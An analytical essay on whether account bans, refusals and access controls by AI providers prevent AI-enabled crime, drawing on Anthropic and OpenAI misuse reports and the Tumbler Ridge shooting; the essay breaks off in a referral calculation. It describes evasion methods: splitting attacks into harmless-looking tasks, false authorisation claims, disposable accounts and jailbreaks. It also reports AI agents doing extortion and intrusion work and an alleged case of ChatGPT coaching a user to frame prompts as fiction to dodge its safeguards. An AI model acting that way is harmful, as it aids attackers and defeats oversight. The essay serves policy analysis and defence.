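# Can banning malicious users from advanced AI prevent AI-enabled crime?

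## What an access ban is and what it would have to do

An access ban is any rule that keeps a person, a group or a country from using an AI system. The companies that run the strongest AI models, including Anthropic (which makes Claude) and OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), close accounts, train their models to refuse criminal requests and reserve some capabilities for vetted customers. These measures are partly meant to prevent crime, on the reasoning that AI makes some offenders more dangerous, so taking it away should make them less so. But an offender who loses one AI system still wants to commit the crime and often has other ways to do it.

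### AI-enabled crime

*A Criminology of Machines* (Campedelli, 2025) describes three types of AI crime that Hayward and Maas proposed in 2021. In crimes with AI, a person uses it as a tool. Crimes against AI target the system itself, for instance by corrupting the data it learns from. In crimes by AI, the system's autonomy leads to the unlawful act, as when an AI agent bought illegal goods online. Access bans mainly address crimes with AI, where a human offender depends on a tool that somebody else controls.

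Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, describes cases of fraud, computer intrusion and help with a weapon. In the fraud case, a studio in China ran a network of more than 20 dating apps and advertised its service as fully human. In two weeks of April 2026, Claude played over 4,700 invented people on these apps and talked to at least 25,000 real ones, who paid to keep messaging. Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding money not to publish it, carried out the intrusions. They took more than a terabyte of data from one technology provider, including millions of payment card records. In the weapon case, a cell in northern Yemen used Claude in place of software engineers to write guidance software for a rocket, which it then test-fired. The test appears to have failed, and within hours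 the cell returned to Claude to ask why.

How much a ban can achieve depends on uplift, the additional harm a person can do with AI compared with what they could do without it. The evidence on uplift is mixed. *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (2026) describes a test in which researchers asked models for criminal help over a series of prompts. The models gave limited useful information without an advanced jailbreak, an input that gets a model to give help it should refuse. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the research on AI risks, finds strong evidence that criminal groups use AI in their cyber operations, but leaves open whether attacks have become larger or more severe overall. I don't find the test very reassuring, because it measured advice, and the dating-app studio already knew how to run its scheme but needed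 a way to write some 2.4 million messages in a fortnight.

### AGI and superintelligence

Much of the worry about AI-enabled crime concerns systems stronger than those in these cases. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is an AI system able to do most intellectual work about as well as people. *AGI*, a briefing from METR, a group that evaluates AI models, gives a similar definition as the common one and notes that sources differ. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) tries to make the idea measurable by scoring AI systems against the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, across ten abilities worth 10 percent each. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27 percent and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57 percent. Both scored zero on storing new long-term memories.

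Whether a given system counts as AGI therefore depends on the definition, as *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out. If the definition requires parity across the whole range of abilities, one serious gap disqualifies the system. An offender does not need the whole range. A thief who wants to break into company networks needs a system that is good at that task, and such a system may be well short of AGI.

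Superintelligence is an AI system far better than people at nearly all intellectual work. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) write in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* that humanity appears to be heading for systems close to this, which would substantially outperform human experts across many cognitive domains.

### Four kinds of ban

The word "ban" covers four measures that work at different points.

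| Measure | What sets it off | Where it acts |
|---|---|---|
| Account ban: the provider closes one account | The user's conduct so far | On the account, after some use |
| Refusal: the model declines a request | What the user asks for | On a single request or answer |
| Exclusion of a class: the provider shuts out a country, nationality or other group | Who or where the user is | At sign-up and, if the provider checks location, at each connection |
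| Trusted access: only users who have passed a check get riskier capabilities | The result of the check | Before those capabilities open |

All four depend on the model being hosted, meaning that it runs on the provider's computers. People reach it through a website or through software that presents an API key, a secret code used to grant access and bill the key's owner. Everything a user sends and receives passes through the provider's computers, so the provider can intervene at several points.

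*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical developer that uses most of these measures. New users go through know-your-customer (KYC) checks, modelled on banks' duty to identify customers and watch for suspicious use. A safety classifier, which is a program separate from the model, then screens each request and blocks those it flags as dangerous. The model is also trained to refuse such requests, and another classifier screens its answers before the user sees them. Someone who keeps sending suspicious requests gets a temporary suspension, then a warning, then an account ban. If the record is bad enough, a human reviews it and reports the user to the authorities.

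A user whose request is refused keeps the account and can try again with different wording. An account ban closes the account, but the same person with a new email address looks like a new customer unless the provider checks identity, which is why Clymer and colleagues pair bans with know-your-customer (KYC) checks. Excluding a whole class of users requires no evidence against any individual, so it shuts out many innocent people, and it misses every offender outside the class. Trusted access, which OpenAI uses for some security work, requires users to show good standing before they get access.

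None of these measures works on a model that a person runs on their own computer. Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, explains that a trained model is both a file that people can copy and share and a tool that they can use. A provider that hosts the model lets people use it without giving them the file. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the file and run it without signing up, so the maker has no account to close. The model may still be trained to refuse some requests, but the user can retrain it without the maker knowing.

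An access ban may not disable what a user has already built with the model. In one of Anthropic's cases, a consultant probably based in Bamako used Claude to build a surveillance platform for Mali's state intelligence service, covering roughly 25 million SIM cards. The finished platform ran on local models. Anthropic banned the account, which stopped the consultant's engineering work with Claude, but acknowledged that the ban did not affect the platform already in use.

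### What has to go right

For an account ban to prevent a crime, the provider must find the offender before the AI has done its part. The offender must then stay out, and must have nothing else that would serve nearly as well. As a formula:

**share of crime prevented = share of offenders detected in time × share of those who stay out × share of those who find no adequate substitute**

"Crime" here means crime that people set out to commit with the provider's model, and each share applies only to the offenders left over from the step before. Suppose, with figures invented for the purpose, that 1,000 people are using a hosted model for crime. The provider detects 80 percent of them in time and bans those 800. Half of the 800 stay out, which leaves 400. Half of the 400 find no adequate substitute. The bans have stopped 200 people out of 1,000:

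0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.2

With 80 percent detection, this provider achieves 20 percent prevention, and perfect detection would raise that only to 25 percent. Keeping out three quarters of the people it bans, instead of half, would raise it to 30 percent without better detection (0.8 × 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.3).

Detection is "in time" only if it comes before the offender has what they need. Later detections do not count toward the first share, however many accounts the provider closes. When Anthropic banned the Yemeni cell, for example, the cell had already built an offline simulation toolkit that did not rely on Claude.

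Ban evasion, which means returning to a service after a ban or using it despite one, lowers the second share. An offender can open a new account, use a stolen API key, or buy access from a reseller, a middleman who often lacks the provider's permission. The third share falls when there is more displacement, the criminologists' term for a blocked offender switching to something else, in this case another model, tool or method. The offender may switch to a rival company's model, an open-weight model, or a model made by distillation, which means training one model on the answers of a stronger one. The offender may also stop using AI, since the old way of committing the crime is an adequate substitute if the uplift was small.

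The same chain applies to the other measures with small changes. For a refusal, detection means recognising the dangerous request, and staying out means the offender can't get the same help by rewording it. For trusted access, the provider has to identify the offender when it checks who may have access, rather than during misuse. When a government or company excludes a class of users, every offender outside that class counts as undetected.

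Nobody knows the real values. *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* notes that incident reports rarely specify which AI model the offender used or how its defences performed. The formula also counts all offenders equally, although some are more dangerous than others. Those who escape detection are likely to be the skilled ones, who are also best at getting back in and setting up a substitute. Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 offenders cause half of all the harm, and the other 900 cause the rest in equal shares. If the 200 offenders whom the bans stop are all among the 900, harm falls by about 11 percent, not 20.

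### Preventing a crime, delaying it, and leaving evidence

A ban that fails to prevent a crime may still slow it down, and Clymer and colleagues base their method on this delay. Their hypothetical developer pays a team of testers to get harmful answers out of the protected model and records how long they take. When a tester would have been banned, the developer tells them so and adds a time penalty instead of closing the account. It estimates the penalty by having a separate team try to get past the identity checks.

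The measured delay then goes into a model of risk:

R = a · D · ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here *a* is the expected number of attempts, *D* the damage from a successful one, *p(t)* the chance of success for someone who invests time *t*, and *f(t)* the distribution of the time that offenders are willing to invest. Safeguards increase the time an offender needs without changing the offender's abilities. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a novice with an unprotected model reaches a one-in-ten chance of success after 20 days. If getting round the safeguards takes another 15 days, the novice reaches the same chance on day 35. Offenders who would give up before then never reach it, so for them the delay amounts to prevention, while more patient offenders reach it 15 days later than they otherwise would.

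Clymer and colleagues call this a toy model with highly uncertain parameters and warn that the argument is hard to make where a few requests are enough to cause serious harm. An offender who needs only one good answer may get it before being banned.

Added cost works in a similar way, and it affects some crimes more than others. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (Zhuo, Ding and colleagues, 2026) describes attackers who profit even at very low success rates because each attempt costs them almost nothing. If bans make each attempt more expensive, some attempts stop being profitable. This matters less to a cell that wants one working rocket, because it isn't trying to make a profit.

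Providers can also gather evidence before they ban an account. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* describes a procedure in which investigators study the activity and, where they can, work out who is behind it, then ban the accounts and share findings with governments and others when relevant. In the ShinyHunters cases, the company also contacted victims. An arrest or a warning to a victim may prevent more crime than closing the account does. But a ban can also cut off evidence, because the first provider can no longer observe an offender who moves to another service.

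### The hope and the doubt

The case for access bans starts from the fact that relatively few organisations build the strongest AI models, and they can keep those models on their own computers. Shevlane uses the term structured access for letting people use an AI system only through a controlled interaction, which limits what they can do with it and their ability to copy or alter it. The developer can offer different capabilities to different users, watch for abuse, and withdraw a capability that turns out to be harmful. None of this is possible once other people have the model on their own machines. Laboratories that print DNA to order already do something comparable when they screen orders for dangerous sequences. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) adds that how capable a system becomes and who may obtain that capability are separate decisions, so progress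 need not mean open access for everyone. Anthropic's misuse cases provide some support for restricting access. Apart from one instance of illicit distillation, none of them involved the company's Fable or Mythos models, which were its most capable and had the tightest safeguards, though a company can only report the misuse it has found.

The main arguments against a ban are that capability spreads and that intent is hard to see. Zhuo and colleagues argue that access controls fail once capable models are widely available, and that even a closed model can leak, or others can replicate it or independently build an equivalent. Barnett and colleagues, who count structured access among the useful tools, agree that such spread could make control impossible. Intent is hard to see because knowledge and tools can be dual-use, meaning that they serve both legitimate and harmful ends. Information that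 helps someone make a biological weapon may also help someone make a vaccine. Anthropic also observes that overt malice is often a sign of an unsophisticated actor, since capable ones know that providers are watching and disguise their requests. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from one Iranian actor who was building phishing pages and malware, but the safeguards were less effective when the same actor split the work into small pieces that looked like ordinary web development.

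## Millions of closed accounts at Anthropic and OpenAI

### How a provider finds and closes an account

Detection begins with software, because a provider's staff could never read everything that users send. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes classifiers, built from Claude models, that each check conversations for one type of violation as they happen. They have to process trillions of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) without disrupting harmless use. If a classifier detects possible spam or malware production, the system can add instructions that steer Claude's answer or, in a few cases, stop the answer. Anthropic also summarises each interaction and analyses all the summaries from one account together, which can reveal misuse that no single interaction shows, such as a propaganda campaign made up of unremarkable posts.

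Human investigators look for what the software misses. At Anthropic, they compare outside threat data with activity on Claude and watch hacker forums. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) calls this work a "safety net". Some cases start with a tip from another company. OpenAI began investigating a Cambodian network running investment, romance and gambling scams after a lead from WhatsApp, according to *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026).

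Since one offender may hold several accounts, investigators also look for accounts run by the same person. OpenAI (2025) concluded that a single Russian-speaking operator ran several ChatGPT accounts, and linked them to criminal groups after seeing evidence of the work in those groups' Telegram channel. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) describes someone who had signed up to ChatGPT with an email address that was reportedly also used to send phishing messages.

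Outside information of this kind can expose an account before its owner uses it. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes a North Korean group that hides malware in fake job tests. In October 2024 the group created four Claude accounts, using internet addresses and domains that security researchers had already linked to North Korea. Automated checks banned two immediately, and the group abandoned the other two without sending a prompt.

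In less clear-cut cases, users may first receive a warning or a suspension. Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* gives three grounds for a ban: repeatedly violating the usage policy, creating an account from an unsupported location, and breaching the terms of service. A banned user can still log in to fill out an appeal form, which goes to the company's Safeguards team. OpenAI also accepts appeals against both warnings and account closures.

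### What 11.4 million bans can and can't tell us

Anthropic (2026) reports that it banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026. In the same months it received 398,000 appeals, about 3.5 for every 100 bans, and overturned 42,000 bans, so about 10.6 percent of appeals succeeded. Earlier ban counts were far smaller. Anthropic (2025) counted 1.1 million bans in the second half of 2024. Anthropic's counts for 2025 were 690,000 in the first half and 1.45 million in the second.

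| Half-year | Bans | Appeals | Bans overturned | Appeals per 100 bans | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3 | 4.2% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 5.1 | 2.9% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6 | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5 | 10.6% |

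Anthropic's bans rose almost eightfold from one half-year to the next, and the success rate of appeals tripled. The company publishes these figures without explaining either change. The number of criminal users may have grown, or Anthropic may have started banning more readily and made more mistakes.

The 10.6 percent is a share of appeals, whereas a false-positive rate is the share of innocent users whom the provider wrongly bans. Calculating that rate requires the number of innocent users and the number of wrongful bans, and the appeals data include neither. Someone banned by mistake may not bother to appeal if opening another account is easy, while a spammer loses nothing by trying. The published figures don't show how often Anthropic made mistakes among users who never appealed. If every reversal corrected a mistake, at least 42,000 bans were wrong, which is under 0.4 percent of the total.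 If mistakes were just as common among users who never appealed, the number would be about 1.2 million.

The total also doesn't measure how many criminals Anthropic banned, because the company doesn't break it down by reason. A programmer who signs up from an unsupported country counts the same as an extortionist. Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned after verification* (2026) reports complaints from people who say they lost their accounts after proving their identity with Russian documents. OpenAI may also close an account because its owner hasn't completed an identity or age check; customers in Italy have 60 days to finish the age check. And an offender who opens fifty accounts can be banned fifty times.

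Anthropic's child-safety figures come closer to counting suspected crimes. In the same six months, the company sent 15,079 reports to NCMEC, the US clearing house for reports of child sexual exploitation. Most, 12,614, came from matching uploads against databases of known abuse images. A match leaves little doubt about what the user uploaded, while the purpose of a request for computer code is usually harder to establish.

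### Why most flagged users can be innocent

Even a very accurate detector flags mostly innocent people when offenders are rare. Take an invented provider with 100 million users, of whom 1 in 10,000 is malicious. That makes 10,000 malicious users and 99,990,000 others. The detector catches 95 percent of the malicious users, or 9,500 people. It wrongly flags only 0.1 percent of the others, but there are so many of them that this comes to 99,990 people. The share of flagged users who are malicious is then:

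9,500 / (9,500 + 99,990) ≈ 0.087

About 9 percent of the flagged users are malicious, and the rest are innocent. Catching every malicious user would raise the malicious share only to 9.1 percent. To make half the flags correct, the provider would have to cut wrongful flags by about 90 percent, to fewer than one in every 10,000 innocent users.

This is why a careful provider wants a second check before it closes an account. Suppose reviewers clear 99 percent of the innocent users and mistakenly clear 5 percent of the malicious ones. The provider then bans about 1,000 innocent users and 9,025 malicious ones, so 90 percent of the bans are right. But at ten minutes per account, the review takes over 18,000 hours, or about a year of full-time work for ten people. At the same pace, reviewing Anthropic's 11.4 million bans would have taken more than 2,000 full-time reviewers for the six months, so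 software probably made most of those decisions alone.

A provider can avoid the review by banning only when the detector is nearly certain, but it then misses more offenders who disguise their requests. If it bans on weaker evidence without review, it will wrongly ban some customers, which does the provider little harm but may seriously harm a customer whose work depends on the account.

### The 832 accounts

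Anthropic has published much more about one small group of banned users. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analyses 832 accounts that automated safeguards and human investigators found, and that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. These 832 were only some of the accounts banned for such activity in that year. The researchers picked the ones with enough detail to match the user's conduct to MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' techniques.

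Of the 832 users, 560 (67.3 percent) used AI for malware work. Only 54 (6.5 percent) used it for lateral movement, which Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) describes as navigating deep inside a compromised network. So the typical user wanted help preparing an attack. A ban at that stage is well timed because there may be no victim yet, but the user keeps any code Claude has already written.

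Guru and colleagues also gave each user a risk score from 0 to 100, which adds together the threat the person poses, the model's contribution and the actual or potential impact. A person who builds working malware therefore gets a substantial score even if nobody has used it in an attack. The researchers say the score measures how concerning a case is and doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed. The share of users at medium risk or higher rose from 33 percent in the first half of the year to 56 percent in the second.

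Technical skill correlated only weakly with the rest of the score (0.28). The least skilled users employed about 16 different techniques on average, and the most skilled about 20. Bans may mostly catch clumsy offenders, but catching them is worth more than it used to be if Claude lets them use nearly as many techniques as experts.

But everyone in the sample was caught, so the study can't show what share of malicious users Anthropic catches. The requirement for detail probably skews the sample further, because the North Korean group that never sent a prompt left no techniques to record, and someone who asks one harmless-looking question per account leaves very few.

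The reported rise in risk is also hard to interpret, because better detection alone could produce it. In an invented example, 400 serious and 400 minor offenders are active in each half of the year. In the first half, the provider catches 100 serious and 200 minor offenders, so a third of its sample is serious. In the second half, it gets better at spotting serious offenders and catches 256 of them, along with another 200 minor ones. The serious share of its sample rises to 56 percent, matching the reported rise, although the offenders haven't changed.

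Guru and colleagues accept that improved detection may have contributed. They also note that requests connected with finding accounts inside a victim's network rose by 8.9 percent, while phishing requests fell by 8.6 percent. This fits their view that offenders are using AI in later stages of an attack. But the change comes from the same sample, and better detection of intruders could also explain some of it.

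### What happened before the ban

Two of Anthropic's cases from 2025 show how much an offender can do before a ban. In the first, made public in August, a criminal used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to steal data and demand money for keeping it private. The criminal gave the agent a file of standing instructions that falsely described the work as authorised security testing. Claude Code scanned thousands of corporate remote-access gateways, helped break into networks and sorted the stolen records. It also analysed victims' finances to decide how much to demand and wrote the ransom notes. The demands ranged from $75,000 to more than $500,000.

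Anthropic found that the operation potentially affected at least 17 organisations in a single month, including healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies. The company then banned the accounts, but this came too late for those 17 because it couldn't bring back the stolen records or cancel the threats to publish them. The ban may still have helped the organisations that would have been targeted next. At 17 a month, each week of delay meant about four more. The formula for the share of crime prevented counts offenders, so it leaves out the benefit of stopping a serial offender partway through.

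The second case was an espionage campaign by a group that Anthropic identified as Chinese and state-sponsored. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports roughly 30 targets, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and confirms a handful of successful intrusions. The operators told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms. Their software split the attack into small technical tasks that each looked legitimate, and Claude carried out 80 to 90 percent of the hands-on work. Anthropic eventually detected the group because the attack was sustained, so much of the misuse had to happen before Anthropic could recognise it.

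Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025 and investigated for ten days, banning accounts as it identified them. That is quick for an investigation, but the attack moved faster. In Anthropic's examples, Claude needed one to four hours to find a weakness and get into a system, and two to six hours to extract and sort a database. The group also appears to have passed its access to other teams. Banning accounts could not remove those teams from a victim's network, but a warning might lead the victim to remove them, and Anthropic notified affected organisations.

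Other cases from 2025 varied widely in timing. A Chinese actor used Claude for nine months in a campaign against Vietnamese telecommunications companies and government databases. In another case, malware appeared on VirusTotal, a public site for checking suspicious files, within two hours of Claude generating the code. In one of Anthropic's more recent cases, the offender still needed only about three hours to get from a single stolen developer token, a kind of digital key, to full control of a victim's cloud systems. A provider that relies on human investigation will usually be too slow to stop such an attack, and will depend on a classifier to block the requests as they arrive.

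### ScopeCreep and the disposable account

OpenAI's *Operation “ScopeCreep”* (2025) describes a Russian-speaking malware developer who had planned for bans. The developer signed up to ChatGPT with temporary email addresses, used each account for one conversation about one small improvement to the code, then dropped it and opened another. One conversation was about a failing web request and another about changing the settings of Windows Defender, Microsoft's antivirus program. The finished malware was disguised as a popular aiming aid for video games and could steal passwords and notify the developer of new victims over Telegram.

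Someone who works like this loses almost nothing when an account is banned, because they have already finished with it. The activity is also harder to detect, since each account holds only one fragment of the project. OpenAI still found this operation through its large-scale screening for cyber abuse, and it banned all the accounts it had connected to it. It also got the company hosting the malicious code to take it down, which probably did more for potential victims than the bans. Some copies were likely already in circulation, but OpenAI saw no sign of wide distribution.

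OpenAI finds this case encouraging because the malware developer's use of ChatGPT, though it sped up the work, also gave the company a chance to discover the malware at what looked like an early stage. OpenAI would have seen nothing if the developer had written the code unaided. The argument is good for this case, but it depends on the offender choosing a hosted model that somebody monitors.

### The providers' case for banning

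OpenAI disrupted and reported more than 40 networks between February 2024 and October 2025, according to *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (Nimmo, Bumanglag and colleagues, 2025). Nimmo and colleagues found that offenders were mostly adding AI to old methods to move faster. Taking AI away from such offenders slows them down, but they can still use the old methods.

Some offenders depend more heavily on AI. Anthropic's August 2025 report describes North Koreans who held remote programming jobs at Western companies under false identities to earn money for the regime's weapons programmes. They seemed unable to write basic code or handle professional messages without Claude, and about 80 percent of their use was consistent with holding down a job. Such a worker could be in trouble within a day of losing access, unless they switched to one of the many other models that can do ordinary programming.

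Bans also don't always keep people out. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that an influence operation, probably Russian, returned and used ChatGPT to write prompts apparently meant for other companies' video models. In the Cambodian scam case, OpenAI banned the existing accounts and blocked new registrations, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT*.

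The North Korean group with the fake job tests is the clearest success in these reports. Anthropic caught the group before it sent a prompt, and it never returned to the two accounts that were left. But the group went on to develop new malware and compromise more than 140 victims, according to outside research that Anthropic cites. The ban may have denied the group some help, but it evidently didn't need Claude to continue its campaign.

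The providers' stronger argument is that investigating malicious accounts produces useful intelligence. After the extortion case, Anthropic began building a classifier for that type of attack and gave technical details to partners, so one late ban may lead to earlier bans elsewhere. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes how an inquiry into some AI-generated social media posts uncovered a fake think tank with copied academic work and an index favorable to Russia. OpenAI could then expose the whole operation, which is more useful than closing the accounts that wrote the posts.

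The harm that these account closures prevent is much harder to estimate. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a romance scam in Indonesia that was likely defrauding hundreds of people a month. The main evidence for its size was what the scammers typed into ChatGPT. OpenAI could not independently verify what they wrote, and it sees no more of their messages once it closes the accounts.

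The same OpenAI report describes a case in which waiting to ban a user was useful. A user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert campaign against the Japanese prime minister, and the model refused. The user later asked it to edit status reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT. The reports also described a much larger effort to silence critics of the Chinese government, with at least hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and AI models running on the operators' own machines. OpenAI then banned the account. If OpenAI had banned it right after the first request, the company would have learned far less, and the campaign would probably have gone ahead anyway.

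## The Tumbler Ridge shooter's second account

In June 2025, OpenAI closed the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, a teenager in the small town of Tumbler Ridge in northern British Columbia, after she described scenarios involving gun violence. The company did not tell the police. On 10 February 2026 she killed eight people and then herself, and OpenAI later discovered that she had been using a second account. In its extortion and espionage cases, Anthropic banned the offenders after they had broken into their victims' networks. OpenAI banned Van Rootselaar eight months before the shooting, so late detection can't explain why the ban failed to prevent it.

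### From the ban to the shooting

Two weeks after the shooting, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, gave the company's version of events in a letter to Canada's AI minister. OpenAI's software detected Van Rootselaar's account and passed it to human reviewers, who considered whether she had broken the usage policy and whether to refer her to the police. The company banned her but made no referral. She then set up another account. By September 2025 she was discussing a gun accessory with ChatGPT, according to chats published by the magazine Mother Jones and described in *New report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's AI chats 'deeply disturbing'* (Owen, 2026).

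On 10 February she killed two members of her family at home, then five pupils and an educational assistant at the local secondary school. OpenAI began contacting the RCMP, Canada's national police, two days later, according to Mother Jones (2026).

OpenAI has a system for recognising banned users who come back, but O'Leary acknowledged that it had missed the shooter. The company found her second account only after her name became public. Presumably something in the account pointed to her, and an identity check at sign-up might have kept her from opening it.

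### The threshold for telling the police

OpenAI needed less evidence to close an account than to call the police. A violation of its usage policy was enough for a ban, but reviewers had to find "credible and imminent planning" for a referral. O'Leary wrote that they had not found it in what they could see at the time. Mother Jones quotes a policy summary that OpenAI posted in August 2025, two months after the ban, which said the company "may" refer a case if reviewers found an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others. OpenAI did not refer users at risk of harming themselves, out of respect for their privacy.

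O'Leary's description of the later changes suggests why the chats fell short. OpenAI loosened its criteria because a dangerous user may not discuss "the target, means, and timing" of an attack with ChatGPT, so at least one of these was probably missing in June 2025. The imminence requirement was also an obstacle, because the attack was eight months away and Van Rootselaar may not yet have decided on it. If the reviewers applied the rule correctly, as they may well have, the fault was in the rule, which didn't suit a danger that builds up over months.

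O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the June 2025 account under its new criteria. Mental health and behavioural experts now help with difficult cases, and the company promised direct contacts with Canadian police and better detection of people who return after a ban. She dates the work with experts to "several months" before her letter, so OpenAI may have started loosening its criteria before the shooting. But new criteria only help with old cases if someone reviews them again. Osman (2026) reports in *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* that the AI minister, Evan Solomon, asked OpenAI in March 2026 to reassess every message it had flagged in the past year. A similar review in late 2025, under the looser criteria, could have alerted police to Van Rootselaar before the attack.

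David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, said it was "cold comfort" to the families that the new criteria would have led to a referral. According to CP24, he argued that AI companies can't be trusted to set their own thresholds and called for a national minimum standard.

### What the lawsuits allege

Families and victims filed seven lawsuits in April 2026 against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. In September, 30 more plaintiffs brought the total to 37 claims (Global News, *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*). The new plaintiffs, staff and students who had witnessed the shooting, want damages, measures to prevent future incidents, and OpenAI's internal documents on its decision not to inform the police (paNOW, 2026, *OpenAI faces 30 new lawsuits from witnesses to mass shooting*). Later that month British Columbia sued, also over the failure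 to notify the authorities (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*).

The Straits Times' *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026) reports the plaintiffs' most serious allegation, that OpenAI's leaders vetoed an internal safety team's recommendation to tell the police because they put the company's reputation first. EconoTimes' *Lawsuit Alleges ChatGPT Engaged With Teen’s Attack Planning Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026) reports that the husband of the murdered educational assistant, in an amended complaint of 8 December 2026, alleges that OpenAI rejected the recommendation twice.

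OpenAI accepts that it considered a referral. It denies that concern for its image or valuation influenced the decision, and says that Altman was not involved. The plaintiffs claim that Chris Lehane, the company's head of global affairs, took part in the original decision, which Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, has called "absolutely false". No court has ruled on these allegations.

In April, Altman wrote to the town that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted the police (Turki, 2026, *OpenAI apologizes for not reporting Canada mass shooter*). But OpenAI disputes that the law required it to. In its motion to dismiss the suits, it rejects a comparison with psychotherapists, who have a special duty to warn when a patient seriously threatens a readily identifiable person (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits*). The company also told the court that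 more than 10,000 messages made no reference to the school or any plaintiff. Like the old referral threshold, this defence gives weight to the lack of a specific plan. Under its new criteria, OpenAI may report a user who has named no target, which goes beyond what it says the law requires. The hearing on the motion is due on 11 February 2027.

### What the second account added

Van Rootselaar took two guns from her home, according to authorities cited in a press article reposted by Edelson, a law firm for the plaintiffs. ChatGPT was not the source of her guns or the start of her troubles. Mother Jones describes a history of suicidal thoughts, involuntary hospitalisation and heavy engagement with violent and extremist material online.

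On 3 December 2026 a U.S. federal judge, Jacqueline Scott Corley, ordered the release of most of the shooter's ChatGPT conversations quoted in the court filings, with specific guidance on weapons redacted. OpenAI had cited privacy law and the police investigation as reasons to keep them secret, but neither the police nor the province had asked for secrecy, according to CP24's *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). The parties still have to settle how much of the complete logs to seal.

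From what is known so far, ChatGPT gave her some technical help and a lot of attention through the second account. Owen describes ChatGPT praising the gun accessory Van Rootselaar had 3D-printed and helping her with a fault in it. The amended complaint also alleges that ChatGPT wrote violent stories, discussed firearms and attack planning, and advised her to present her prompts as fiction to avoid its safeguards. According to the complaint, ChatGPT last messaged her on the day of the shooting.

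The uplift is hard to judge. The technical help made a difference only if she used the accessory in the attack and could not have fixed it another way. The encouragement may have mattered more. Several threat assessors, who judge whether a person is likely to become violent, told Mother Jones that chatbots can accelerate violent thinking and planning, partly by reflecting users' own ideas back at them. One cautioned that such cases don't necessarily prove the technology alone can cause violence, because a shooter usually has several influences.

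OpenAI accuses the plaintiffs of quoting selectively. It told the court that ChatGPT had refused over 1,800 of the shooter's prompts and urged her more than 500 times to seek professional help. After a series of cautious answers in autumn 2025, she complained about the newer version and said she would use another AI model. Her use of ChatGPT then fell by more than 90 percent, according to the company. If she did switch, changes to the model's behaviour displaced her to another service after the ban had failed to keep her out.

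The 1,800 refusals support OpenAI's case by showing that the model often declined to help, but they also weaken it, because each refusal was a chance for the company to notice her. The total may cover both accounts, and some refusals may have had nothing to do with violence. Still, unless nearly all of them came before the ban, the second account produced warnings that OpenAI either missed or didn't act on.

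If the ban had kept Van Rootselaar off ChatGPT, she would have lost some technical help and a source of encouragement, but she would still have had guns at home and access to other chatbots. The ban probably would not have stopped the shooting, unless ChatGPT's encouragement was what finally led her to act.

### What a referral might have done

After a referral, the police could have visited the house, talked to her family, looked for guns and involved doctors. But they had dealt with her before without removing the danger, so one more report might not have changed much. In 2023 officers went to her home after she started a fire while on drugs. At one point police also confiscated guns from the home and later returned them, though those were not the guns she used in the attack.

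But this report would have told the police something new. They knew about the confiscated guns and the fire, but not about the chats. OpenAI had the chats, but probably knew nothing about the guns or her hospitalisation. Mother Jones notes that in many mass shootings, relatives, teachers or colleagues had each seen some of the warning signs, but nobody knew about all of them. Threat assessment teams, which combine mental health and law enforcement expertise, try to put these signs together before deciding what to do. OpenAI's reviewers could not do this from the chats alone.

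Mother Jones wrote that it is hard to know whether a report to police would have prevented the attack. That doesn't settle whether OpenAI should have made one, because even a one-in-ten chance of saving eight people would justify many hours of police work. But in June 2025, the reviewers could not know that this account would matter more than the others they had flagged.

### The cost of a low threshold

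Like bans, referrals would mostly affect harmless people, because attackers are so rare. Mother Jones reports that ChatGPT has more than 800 million users. Suppose, with invented figures, that 80 of them are planning an attack, and that OpenAI refers 64 of those 80 to the police, along with one in every 100,000 of the other users. It would then refer about 8,000 harmless people, or 125 for every attacker referred.

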